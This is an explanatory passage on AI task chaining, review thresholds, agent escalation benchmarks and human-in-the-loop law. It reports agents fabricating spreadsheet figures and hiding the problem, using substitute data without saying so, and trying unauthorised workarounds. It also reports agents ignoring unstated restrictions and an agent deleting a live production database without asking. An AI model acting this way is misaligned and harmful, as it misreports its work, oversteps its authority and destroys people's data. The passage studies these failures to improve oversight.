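Steady improvement in AI can produce uneven savings because a firm chooses among a limited number of arrangements. Demirer and colleagues show this with the second and third steps of the earlier example, varying AI quality, α, between 0 and 1. AI succeeds at the easy step with probability α and at the hard step with probability α¹¹, which is close to zero until α is high.

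| AI quality (α) | Cheapest arrangement | Cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.50 | A person does both steps | 14 |
| 0.50 to about 0.92 | A person does the hard step, AI does the easy one with a check | 6 + 4/α |
| Above about 0.92 | AI does both as a chain | 4/α¹² |

Improving the AI from 0.40 to 0.50 saves nothing, because the firm isn't using it. Going from 0.80 to 0.90 saves about 0.6 minutes. Going from 0.93 to 0.94 is a tenth of that improvement but saves about 1.2 minutes, because better AI now raises the success rate of both steps. A firm that tried AI just below a threshold could reasonably conclude that it was barely worth using, but the next model release could make that conclusion wrong.

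Demirer and colleagues compare this pattern to the "productivity J-curve" of steam engines, electricity and computers, which delivered modest gains until firms reorganised production around them. The comparison only partly fits, because productivity in a J-curve can fall before it rises, whereas a firm in this model doesn't use AI until it pays. The model could produce a fall only if it included adoption costs, such as training staff and rebuilding software. In Burnham's article, Shahidi says such costs outweigh the gains until the firm reaches the threshold.

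Better AI could also have little effect at first for a reason unrelated to checking. In *Workflows and Automation*, Trammell (2026) assumes that doing one task makes a worker better at related ones. Workers therefore keep doing some tasks that AI could do, because they need the practice for the tasks it can't. Automating the first few tasks in a group of related tasks adds little to output, and automating the rest adds more.

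### Evidence from how people use Claude

Testing the theory requires knowing which steps AI could do, which it does, and their order. No single dataset has all of this, so Demirer and colleagues combined several. The American occupational database O\*NET lists about 18,000 tasks in more than 850 occupations. Earlier researchers had asked people to judge whether access to a language model would at least halve the time each task takes without loss of quality, and the answer was yes for 44% of the tasks. To measure actual use, the team used the Anthropic Economic Index, which matches millions of conversations with Claude to O\*NET tasks. By this measure, people used AI for 13% of the tasks.

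The Index also labels tasks "automated" or "augmented", but it defines these terms differently from the chaining model. It counts a task as automated if users mostly handed it to Claude, and as augmented if they mostly worked on it with Claude or used it to learn. The labels don't depend on whether anyone checked the output or whether it went to another AI step. Demirer and colleagues therefore treated both labels as AI use.

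O\*NET doesn't record the order of an occupation's tasks, so the researchers had a language model, GPT-5-mini, put them in the most reasonable order. They also used a catalogue of business processes from the American Productivity & Quality Center, in which practitioners have listed the steps in order. They selected 13,482 of its steps, in 525 groups. The catalogue has no information about AI, so they matched each step to the O\*NET task with the most similar wording and copied that task's labels. Only 15% of the steps had a close enough match, and the researchers counted the rest as steps that AI could not do and did not do.

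If firms chain steps, the steps AI does should come in runs. In the O\*NET data, the average run was 1.45 steps long, more than in 1,000 random reorderings of the same tasks. In the practitioners' catalogue, the average was 1.16, compared with 1.09 for random orders. Both differences are far larger than chance would produce, but the runs are very short. More than half of the O\*NET runs must be single steps for the average to be 1.45.

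The theory also implies that people should use AI more often for the same kind of step when they also use it for neighbouring steps. O\*NET groups similar tasks from different occupations, so the researchers could compare, for example, data analysis by astronomers with data analysis by statistical assistants. People were about 11 percentage points more likely to use AI for a task if they also used it for the task immediately before or after. After adjusting for the broad type of occupation, the difference was 5 to 6 points, which is still sizeable given that people use AI for 13% of all tasks. AI use two tasks away made little difference, as expected if chains are short.

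The evidence on fragmentation is mixed. Processes with more steps that AI could do had more steps that it did. In the practitioners' catalogue, AI did a smaller share of the steps when the ones it could do were more scattered. An increase of one standard deviation in the fragmentation index went with a fall of 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations in that share. In O\*NET the estimates were close to zero and not statistically significant. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the effect appears only where somebody has recorded the true order of the steps. That is plausible, but the O\*NET estimates could also be close to zero because fragmentation has no effect. The result for the catalogue also depends on how close a match the researchers required. The estimate was negative at all eleven cut-offs they tried, but without further adjustments it ranged from −0.11 to −0.63.

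A language model that orders tasks may put similar ones next to each other because they sound alike. AI use also depends on what a task is about, so this grouping alone could create runs of AI steps. To test the ordering, the researchers shuffled the steps of 345 documented processes and had GPT-5-mini sort them again. It put 70% of neighbouring pairs in the right direction, compared with 50% for guessing, and reproduced the whole sequence in 24% of the processes. The researchers repeated the test on computer logs of 215,715 real cases, including traffic fines, loan applications and hospital treatment for sepsis, and got almost the same figure for neighbouring pairs. Some of the errors came from terse labels. In a university's travel claims, GPT-5-mini put "Request Payment" first, presumably because it sounds like the employee's claim, but it was the finance system's second-to-last step.

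Rewording the instructions in ten ways barely changed the main results. However, the orders agreed considerably better with one another than with the practitioners, so all ten wordings could have produced the same mistake.

The runs in the practitioners' catalogue are better evidence, since no language model ordered those steps. But similar wording could be a problem there too, because neighbouring steps such as "review requisitions" and "approve requisitions" might match the same O\*NET task and get the same label. That would create a run even if nobody had chained the steps.

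The data show that some people used Claude for one task and that some people, perhaps at other firms, used it for the next task on the list. They contain no actual chain, in which the output of the first task goes unchecked into the second. The Index dates from 2025 and covers conversations, in which a user normally sees every reply, so true chains may have been rare. Demirer and colleagues describe their results as associations rather than causal effects. The evidence supports only the conclusion that AI use clusters along the sequence of work as chaining would predict. Some of the same clustering might well occur because neighbouring tasks both involve writing at a computer.

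### What the formula leaves out

One assumption behind the cost formula is that steps fail independently, which is why it multiplies their success rates. But an illegible scan may make both the entry agent and the query agent fail on the same invoice. When failures overlap like this, the formula underestimates how often the chain succeeds. Two steps that each succeed 90% of the time can then succeed together up to 90% of the time, rather than 81%.

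The formula is too optimistic about retries. Dividing by q assumes that AI is as likely to succeed on an invoice after failing on it as it was before. That is reasonable if failures are random slips. But suppose 10% of the invoices are illegible and AI gets all the others right. With a four-minute check, the formula gives an average of 4.4 minutes per invoice. But AI will never get the illegible ones right, however many times it tries, so a person has to handle them. If each of those takes half an hour, the average is 7 minutes, even if the person tries AI only once per invoice. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automating governance reviews, makes the related point that you can't tell from a success rate on routine cases whether the remaining cases are more expensive than average, as they were at Cabot Bank.

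The formula also counts the reviewer's time for each retry but not the cost of running the AI again, even though the chain in the three-step example needs 3.9 attempts on average. Demirer and colleagues are minimising human time in this part of their model. As Shahidi puts it in Burnham's article, "You're saving on human time cost". For a short text, the cost of running the AI is small enough to ignore. Side effects are a bigger problem, because if a step emails a supplier or releases a payment, running the chain again repeats it. Chains are therefore safer for work that stays inside the firm until someone approves it, such as drafts, calculations and proposed entries.

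The example depends most on the assumption that checking a long chain takes no longer than checking a single step. Demirer and colleagues defend it with the data scientist's report, arguing that checking the report takes the same effort whether AI only drafted it or also ran the analysis behind it, and that only the chance that the report is right differs. This seems true of some outputs, such as programs, which either pass their tests or don't, however AI produced them. A report is a less convincing case, because one based on the wrong data can read as well as a sound one, and a reader may have to open the data to tell which it is.

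In the three-step example, checking step 1 on its own takes 25 minutes, but the formula assumes that a four-minute check of the final output will reveal any mistake in step 1. The chain saves time over assigning the steps separately only if the final check takes less than about nine minutes. If the reviewer had to repeat the full check of step 1 each time, the chain would take several times as long.

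The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognises every failure. Suppose the reviewer in that example catches nine bad outputs out of ten. About 74 of every 100 attempts fail, so the reviewer accepts roughly 7 bad outputs along with about 26 good ones, and more than a fifth of the accepted work is wrong. The same reviewer checking step 3 alone, where AI succeeds 90% of the time, would accept only about one bad output for every 90 good ones. A chain with a low success rate is therefore much riskier when the reviewer is imperfect. The firm wouldn't see the problem in its time records, which would look better because accepting some failures cuts the average time from 15.6 minutes to 12.1.

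A reviewer can't see some mistakes in the final output, such as a price that the entry agent copied from the purchase order instead of the invoice. Such errors have no cost in the model, where a failed attempt never leaves the firm, so a firm can't use the formula to decide how much checking to do when a mistake would be expensive. Demirer and colleagues write that chaining requires AI with a high success rate at each step. Their example satisfies the formula but not that condition, because it includes a step with a 30% success rate.

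### Moving a person's time to the remaining tasks

AI can also be worth using for a task it does worse than a person, because it frees the person for other tasks. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) develops this idea from the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In O-ring production, the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one bad task ruins the whole product. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a cook who follows most but not all of the steps of a recipe.

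In Gans and Goldfarb's model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, Gans describes a manager who spends less time on scheduling.

For example, suppose a manager has six hours for scheduling, hiring and planning, and the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it. With two hours each, the product of the three qualities is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If software does the scheduling, the manager can spend three hours on each of the other two tasks, which raises their product from 4 to 9. The firm gains even if the software is only 45% as good at scheduling as the manager was.

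Further automation is harder to justify because the manager now does better work. Software that also took over hiring would have to be 75% as good at it as the manager originally was. To take over planning as well, it would have to be three times as good as the manager originally was at that. These numbers overstate the increase, since real work doesn't improve in proportion to the hours spent on it, but the standard would still rise with each task if extra time helped less.

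This explains why Gans and Goldfarb find that workers' income can rise when a firm automates part of a job. Each remaining task then matters more to the result. They conclude that when tasks depend on one another in this way, common measures of AI's threat to jobs, which add up each task's exposure, overstate how many workers AI will displace. Demirer and colleagues also object to counting exposed tasks, but their reason is that such counts ignore the order of the tasks. In both models, automating one task changes whether automating another is profitable, so firms may automate several at once even though AI improves gradually.

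In the chaining model, the time that AI saves only lowers costs and doesn't change the quality of accepted work, whereas in O-ring automation it improves the remaining work. A firm could combine the two by having the reviewer spend some of the saved time on a more careful final check. In the three-step example, the check could take twice as long and the chain would still be cheaper than separate steps.

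However, workers may not use the time that a chain frees to check AI's output if checking is the dullest part of their job. Gans, in *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, considers workers who choose to spend extra time on tasks they like. A firm can pay for a minimum amount of time on each task, but this doesn't stop workers from spending longer on their favourites.

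## When is a case too unclear or too risky for AI to finish alone?

The furniture maker's query agent passes a case to a person only if the price difference exceeds a limit, but there are at least four other reasons for an AI to stop.

| Reason to stop | Example | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or conflicting data | The order gives €12 per leg and the contract €12.60 | An answer to a question |
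| Unclear instruction | A manager writes "credit them for the damaged legs", but two customers received damaged legs | An answer to a question |
| A case unlike earlier ones | The supplier offers to take payment in finished tables | Somebody to take over the case |
| Large possible loss | The invoice is for €80,000 | Approval |
| An action that cannot be undone | The payment goes to a new account abroad | Approval before the action |

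A question interrupts a person least, because the agent keeps the case and needs only one fact. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for messages between people and agents, gives the example of a customer who has two open orders and asks to cancel one. The agent sends a colleague a short question with the possible answers listed, and uses a default if nobody replies in time. A default is fine for choosing a report's format, but would be a poor way to decide which order to cancel if the cancellation is final.

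Approval is suitable when the agent has found a single course of action and the only doubt is whether to go ahead. A full handover is suitable when the agent can't list the possible answers and so has no short question to ask. Some instructions are clear but impossible to carry out. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of exchanging a shirt for a larger size that is out of stock. In such cases the agent has to report the problem and get a new goal, since any substitute it picks is a guess.

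### The basic rule

Whether a review is worth its cost depends on four quantities. Let p be the probability that the AI's answer is wrong, L the loss if the firm acts on a wrong answer, c the cost of a review, and m the share of errors that the reviewer misses. If AI finishes the case alone, the expected loss is p × L. If a person reviews it, the firm pays c and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is c + p × m × L. The review is therefore worthwhile when

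p × L × (1 − m) > c

The left side is the loss that a review prevents on average. Dividing both sides by L × (1 − m) gives the error probability above which the AI should hand over the case. The table is based on an assumed review cost of $5 and an assumed miss rate of one error in five (m = 0.2).

| Loss from an error | Hand over if p is above |
|---|---|
| $20 | 31% |
| $200 | 3.1% |
| $2,000 | 0.3% |
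| $20,000 | 0.03% |

If an error costs less than $6.25, a review never pays, even when the AI is certain to be wrong.

The rule has no separate term for whether an action can be undone because L already accounts for it. If the furniture maker overpays a regular supplier by €120, it can ask for a credit note and lose only a few minutes of somebody's time. If it pays a fraudster, it may lose the whole sum. A firm can therefore reduce the need for review by making actions easier to reverse, for example by holding payments to new accounts for a day.

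A question is worth asking at a much lower probability of error than would justify a full review. If a question costs 50 cents of a colleague's time and the colleague certainly knows the answer, asking is worthwhile to avoid a $200 error once the probability of that error is above 0.25%. An agent also has to choose what to ask. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) values a question by how much the answer would reduce uncertainty about the user's goal, and uses this as a training reward. This favours questions that separate the likely readings of an instruction. But an agent can be as unsure about the colour of a chart as about which account to pay, so uncertainty alone doesn't measure the stakes.

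The rule assumes that reviewers never turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose they do so in 1% of the cases where the AI was right, and each such mistake loses as much as an AI error. For a $200 error, the threshold rises from 3.1% to 4.3%. For a $20,000 error, it rises about fortyfold, from 0.03% to about 1.3%, because when the AI is rarely wrong, reviewers' own mistakes cost more than the ones they catch. So the assumption matters most for large sums and reliable AI, which is also where firms are most inclined to insist on a review.

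### From rejecting a case to choosing who does it better

In 1970, the engineer C. K. Chow analysed pattern-recognition software, such as a program for reading printed characters, that can reject a case instead of classifying it. Chow showed that the best policy is to reject a case when the probability of error exceeds a threshold, which depends on how bad a rejection is relative to an error. This *reject option* is the rule above with a reviewer who never misses anything (m = 0). Cabot Bank made the same trade-off when it tuned how readily its software rejected a cheque.

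The reject option considers how reliable the software is, but not what the person is good at. Suppose AI reads a blurred invoice correctly 60% of the time and a clerk 62%, while AI settles a price query correctly 90% of the time and the buyer 98%. If a person has time for only one of the two cases, the reject option sends them the blurred invoice, because the AI's confidence in it is lower. But human review raises the chance of a correct result by only 2 percentage points for the invoice, compared with 8 for the price query.

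*Learning to defer* corrects this by estimating the person's errors as well as the software's. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with the first formulation. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) treats deferring as one more answer the software can give. Training penalizes an ordinary answer if it is wrong and a deferral if the expert is wrong, and the firm can add a penalty for using the expert's time. The software learns from past cases both how to answer and where the expert does better.

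Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, object that earlier methods for learning which cases to pass to people need the human experts' decisions on every training case, although firms normally have at most one person review each case. They add that these methods ignore limits on reviewers' workloads and treat both kinds of error alike, whereas blocking an honest customer and letting a fraud through cost a bank very different amounts. Their method estimates each expert's chance of error from a single decision per case, then assigns all the cases together to minimize the total cost of errors within the workload limits. They tested it on fraud detection with teams of nine simulated analysts, so it is unclear how well it would predict real analysts' errors.

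With agents, the decision to hand over can also come partway through a case. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) proposes that a cheaper model keep updating its estimated chance of success, based on signs of uncertainty in its output, and hand over to a stronger model once that has a higher expected value than continuing. The calculation would be the same for handing over to a person. The paper proves that the method is only as good as the match between these estimates and the model's real success rate, and leaves open whether current language models' estimates are accurate enough.

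### Why one confidence threshold is not enough

A model's confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the model is right, so that about 90 of every 100 answers given with 90% confidence are correct. If the confidence isn't calibrated, the firm puts the wrong p into the rule. Suppose a model reports 99% confidence on each of 1,000 invoices but gets 50 of them wrong. If an error costs $200 and review costs are the same as before, the firm would approve all the invoices without review, because the implied error rate of 1% is below the 3.1% threshold. But the true error rate is 5%, so a $5 review would have prevented an average of $8 in losses per invoice.

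A firm can measure calibration by comparing past confidence with past results, but this becomes impractical when the stakes are high. For a $20,000 error, the threshold is about one error in 3,200 cases. To be 95% sure that the AI's error rate is below that, the firm would need roughly 9,600 similar cases in a row without an error. Few firms make that many decisions of one kind with $20,000 at risk in each. Because nobody can show that the AI is reliable enough, it may be sensible to have a person review every case even if it is.

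Many systems use one fixed threshold, such as sending a person every case below 97% confidence. With the costs above, that threshold is about right for errors that cost $200. But it lets through a case with a 2% chance of a $20,000 error, although a $5 review would prevent $320 in losses on average. It also sends a person any case with a 5% chance of a $20 error, where the same $5 review prevents an average loss of only 80 cents.

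A fixed threshold also doesn't adjust for how busy the reviewers are. If 100 cases a day qualify for review and the staff can handle 40, the firm should start with the cases where review would prevent the largest losses. Reviewing a case then costs more than $5 of somebody's time, because it also takes a place that another case could have had. If reviewing the last case to get a place would prevent a $30 loss, c is in effect $30, and the threshold for a $200 error rises from 3.1% to almost 19%.

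A long queue can also be a sign of an underlying problem that the firm can fix. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* recommends tracking how often agents decline to act, because frequent refusals may come from a missing tool, gaps in the firm's documentation or an unclear policy. Fixing one such problem can remove many cases from the queue at once.

### Rules in current engineering guides

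Engineering guides simplify the rule into a list of conditions, any one of which is enough for an agent to escalate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) lists an estimated chance of success below a threshold, an irreversible action, and a cost that exceeds a budget. *Think Before You Act* (2026) lists prohibited actions, irreversible actions, and real uncertainty about whether an action is allowed. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how engineers build agents, gives sensitive data, irreversible operations, and low confidence as typical triggers.

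These lists are practical because a programmer can mark "delete" and "pay" as irreversible without estimating anyone's losses. They also cover cases in which law or company policy, for instance, requires a person to decide regardless of the sums involved. But the lists don't combine the conditions as the formula does. A strict reading of all three lists would require approval for sending a routine email, which is irreversible but almost harmless. A reversible action with a 4% chance of a $5,000 error might meet none of the conditions, although a review would prevent $160 of losses on average. A firm could fix most of this by requiring higher confidence for larger sums and exempting trivial irreversible actions.

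*Externalization in LLM Agents* also distinguishes approval before an action from review afterwards. Review afterwards avoids a pause but is the weaker check, as with the supermarket's purchase orders.

### Routing mammograms by risk

The best evidence that routing by estimated risk can work comes from medicine. In Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). The software also marked suspicious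 areas for the radiologists.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group, and that radiologists had 44.2% less reading to do with AI. This reduction follows almost directly from sending most examinations to one reader instead of two. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. That makes roughly 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, or 45% fewer.

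Screening with AI found more cancers, but the single readers might still have missed dangerous ones. To test whether the routing was safe, the researchers followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, those diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one was due. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. That is 12% fewer, but chance could explain the difference. The trial aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of all cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got a clear result.

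This is strong evidence for the combination of routing and marking, but the trial can't separate their effects. The marks, the second reader's attention to high-risk cases, or both may explain the extra cancers detected.

Office work also differs from screening in ways that limit the comparison. A radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial supports using a risk score to choose between one person and two, but it didn't test the furniture maker's choice between one person and none. Mammograms are standardised images, and the software had one narrow task, whereas an accounts department gets letters, disputes and odd requests. Two years of follow-up also revealed which cancers the screening had missed. A firm may never learn that it paid a wrong invoice, and without that information it can't tell whether its risk scores are any good.

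### Whether agents ask or stop when they should

In the mammography trial, the AI scored every case and a fixed rule set the number of readers. Many office agents have to detect for themselves when they are stuck, and in experiments from 2025 and 2026 they often carried on instead.

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 people with four agent systems on 16 work tasks. One task was to copy figures from photographed bills into a spreadsheet. An agent that couldn't read the bills made up plausible numbers and delivered the spreadsheet without mentioning the problem. Another agent had trouble extracting figures from the company reports it was given, so it searched the web for other reports and used those. The agents took 88% less time than people on tasks that both completed, but their success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower. Wang and colleagues suspect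 that training is partly responsible, because it may reward a model for producing an output whether or not the output is right. The agents ran on models that are now old. Current models read images much better, but that doesn't tell us what an agent would do with a bill that is illegible.

Other researchers have removed information from a task to see whether an agent asks for it. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five gaps. Missing facts made up 42% of the gaps, ambiguous requests 36% and contradictions 22%. One task was to count "quick pit stops" in motor races without any definition of "quick". The agents had a tool for asking a person questions. Another model simulated the person and answered only questions about a real gap.

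| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |

The table covers the database tasks and counts a task as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of three attempts. On the programming tasks, no model solved more than 9.4% when it had to ask. The scoring is strict, since an agent fails if it misses even one gap. But the agents found few of the gaps, which suggests that their main problem was noticing that something was missing. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model with a reward for relevant questions. It then asked better questions and solved more tasks, so this behaviour depends at least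 partly on training.

Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could look at the database, but only 11% when it saw just the task description. Most gaps became visible only during the work, so a firm can't solve the problem by having the agent ask all its questions at the start.

The same weakness appears in everyday errands. *AppWorld-UL* has 516 tasks in simulated shopping, music and other apps, in which an agent has to ask a question, report that something is impossible, get approval, or do several of these. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, completed 48.6%. GPT-5.5 completed 41.8%, but 78.1% when it was given the information it should have asked for.

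Models differ widely in how often they ask the user about missing information. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each worked through 100 sessions of office tasks with some details left out. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. A low rate isn't always a fault, because asking about harmless gaps wastes a person's time. The paper distinguishes these gaps, which the agent can work around, from those that cause failure and those that lead to a valid result the user didn't want.

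#### Unstated rules and high stakes

An agent is especially unlikely to ask about a rule that nobody mentioned. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 48 tasks with different parts of the instructions missing. When the goal was missing, agents completed only 13.8% of the tasks, a failure that somebody would soon notice. When restrictions were missing, such as which data the agent could open, agents completed 77.5%, about the same as with full instructions. But they followed the restrictions in only 4.7% of runs, compared with 98.7% when the instructions stated them.

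Some of that drop was unavoidable, since no agent can follow a rule it has never seen. But the agents also rarely asked questions, which is more worrying. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to the agents' questions would have raised success by 24 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3 when the restrictions were missing. So an office that doesn't write down its rules can get finished work that looks normal but breaks them, as O2 did with its robots.

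Under the handover rule, an agent should be more cautious when a mistake would do more harm. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 69 routine jobs in running software systems, such as deleting old files or restarting a service. Each job had 32 versions of its instruction, which varied in how clearly they stated the action and its target, and in whether a mistake would affect a shared system and be impossible to undo. Signs of high stakes barely reduced how often the agents went ahead. When they did act, they changed the wrong thing or more than the job required in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the agent. Nearly all the instructions were deliberately vague in some way, so errors would be less common in ordinary work, but the result about stakes doesn't depend on how common vague instructions are.

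#### Giving agents a way to stop

An agent may also keep working after it has seen enough evidence that it can't finish alone. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models programming tasks and then blocked the tasks, for example by making the file that needed repair read-only. When only outside help could unblock the task, the agents had seen enough evidence to establish this in 98.6% of runs, after about 7.5 steps on average. Yet 34% of the runs continued to the 80-step limit. In a few runs, the agent tried workarounds it had no authority to use, always after it had seen this evidence.

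The researchers then added a tool for handing the task to a person, with instructions on when to use it. The share of runs that reached the limit fell from 34% to 6.7%, and the share with unauthorised workarounds fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. Even before this, the agents could end a task and report it as unverified. Kimi K2.5 improved greatly, but Qwen3-Coder-30B seldom used the tool. For Qwen, the researchers added software that watched for a telltale pattern of errors and reminded the model that it could hand over the task. On a separate set of tasks, this raised the handover rate from 16.3% to 42.5%. The tool also led to some premature handovers. In ten runs, the agent gave up on a fault that would have cleared if it had tried again.

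The handover message affects how much work is left for the person. Chen and colleagues had a language model rate the messages, and about a quarter lacked something the recipient needed. Almost all the messages explained what was blocking the task and what help the agent required. The missing information was usually what the agent had already changed and checked, and without it the recipient may have to start again. A form with a required field for completed work would be an easy fix.

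Most of these experiments used software tasks and simulated users. Newer models have replaced many of those tested, so the rates may well have improved. But the results are a good reason not to rely on the agent alone to decide when to stop, particularly for actions that ordinary software can recognise and block.

### The PocketOS deletion

In late April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental companies. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running on Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine job in a test environment, it found that some login details didn't match. AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reports that the agent tried to fix the mismatch without asking for help, by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

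The volume held real customers' data. One API call deleted the database and the backups stored on the volume, and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the founder's account in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. In early May, Wicho (2026) reported in *Cruce de cables* that the data loss had proved temporary.

Several of the reasons to stop applied at once. The login details conflicted, the possible loss was enormous, and the agent could not undo the deletion. A better question from the agent would have prevented the deletion, but so would a login that worked only in the test environment, or a hosting service that held every volume deletion until a person confirmed it. Firms so rarely need to delete a live database that approving each deletion by hand would add almost no work.

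## When do law and company rules require a person?

Even if an AI almost never makes mistakes, a law or company policy may require a person to be involved in any of four ways. Suppose a bank uses AI to assess loan applications. The first kind of rule requires a loan officer to make each decision from the application itself, whatever the AI suggests. The second requires an officer to approve the AI's proposal before it takes effect. The third requires that somebody be able to stop or overrule the software, but most loans can go through without intervention. The fourth allows the AI to decide alone as long as a person reviews the case if the applicant objects.

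| What the rule requires | Legal rule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person makes the decision | California's law on refusing care as medically unnecessary | In force since January 2025 |
| A person approves the decision | EU data protection law, main rule | In force since May 2018 |
| A person approves the decision | UK data protection law, for most uses of sensitive data | In force since February 2026 |
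| A person can intervene | EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies to credit assessment from December 2027 |
| A person reviews on objection | EU data protection law, where a contract or consent allows automated decisions | In force since May 2018 |
| A person reviews on objection | UK data protection law, general rule | In force since February 2026 |
| A person reviews on objection | California's regulations on automated decisions | Apply from 1 January 2027 |
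| A person reviews on objection | Colorado's law on automated decisions | Applies from 1 January 2027 |

These laws all protect individuals, so they wouldn't normally apply when the furniture maker's query agent accepts a price from another company. For that kind of work, the firm's own rules matter more.

### European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right does not apply if the person has explicitly consented, the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, or a law authorises it. A firm that relies on consent or a contract must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

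A firm can't avoid the rule just by having somebody click "approve". In 2018 guidelines, Europe's data protection authorities wrote that the person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in a 2023 case against Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud. Uber argued that employees had looked at the cases, but it didn't show what qualified them to judge, and the court considered their involvement little more than symbolic.

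In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice extended the rule to an earlier step. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay and sells the scores to lenders. An applicant who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges worried that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency wouldn't have to.

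So a decision can count as automated even when there is a person at the end of the workflow. If loan officers nearly always follow the score, another company may have made the decision several steps earlier. The court did not say how often a lender has to depart from a score before it stops counting as the decision.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mainly concerns design. Providers of high-risk systems must build them so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, disregard or reverse their output, stop them, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A separate article requires firms that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The Act does not require a person to approve each loan. It comes closest to that for remote biometric identification, where two people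 generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force in late July moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit assessment, to 2 December 2027. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on such systems excessive and the changes "more cosmetic than real", since the amendment mainly postponed those demands. For now, a European bank must comply with Article 22 of the GDPR but not yet with Article 14 of the AI Act.

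### United Kingdom

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it on 5 February 2026 under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. A firm can now leave most significant decisions to software alone, but it must inform the people affected, let them make representations and contest the decision, and provide human intervention if they ask for it. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a shift from a general prohibition to a more permissive framework based on safeguards. A similar prohibition still applies to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, unless the person explicitly consents or narrow legal conditions are met.

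A decision counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", although ministers can do so by regulation. The test for the intelligence services is much weaker, because their process isn't entirely automated as long as it includes an *opportunity* for a person to accept, reject or influence the decision. Apparently, it would be enough that an analyst could have intervened, even if they never looked at the case.

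### California and Colorado

California's rule for health insurers is the strictest of those in the table. Under the Physicians Make Decisions Act, AI may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified professional must decide, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and circumstances. AI can still sort claims and assemble records. The ban doesn't include approvals, presumably because a wrong approval rarely harms the patient.

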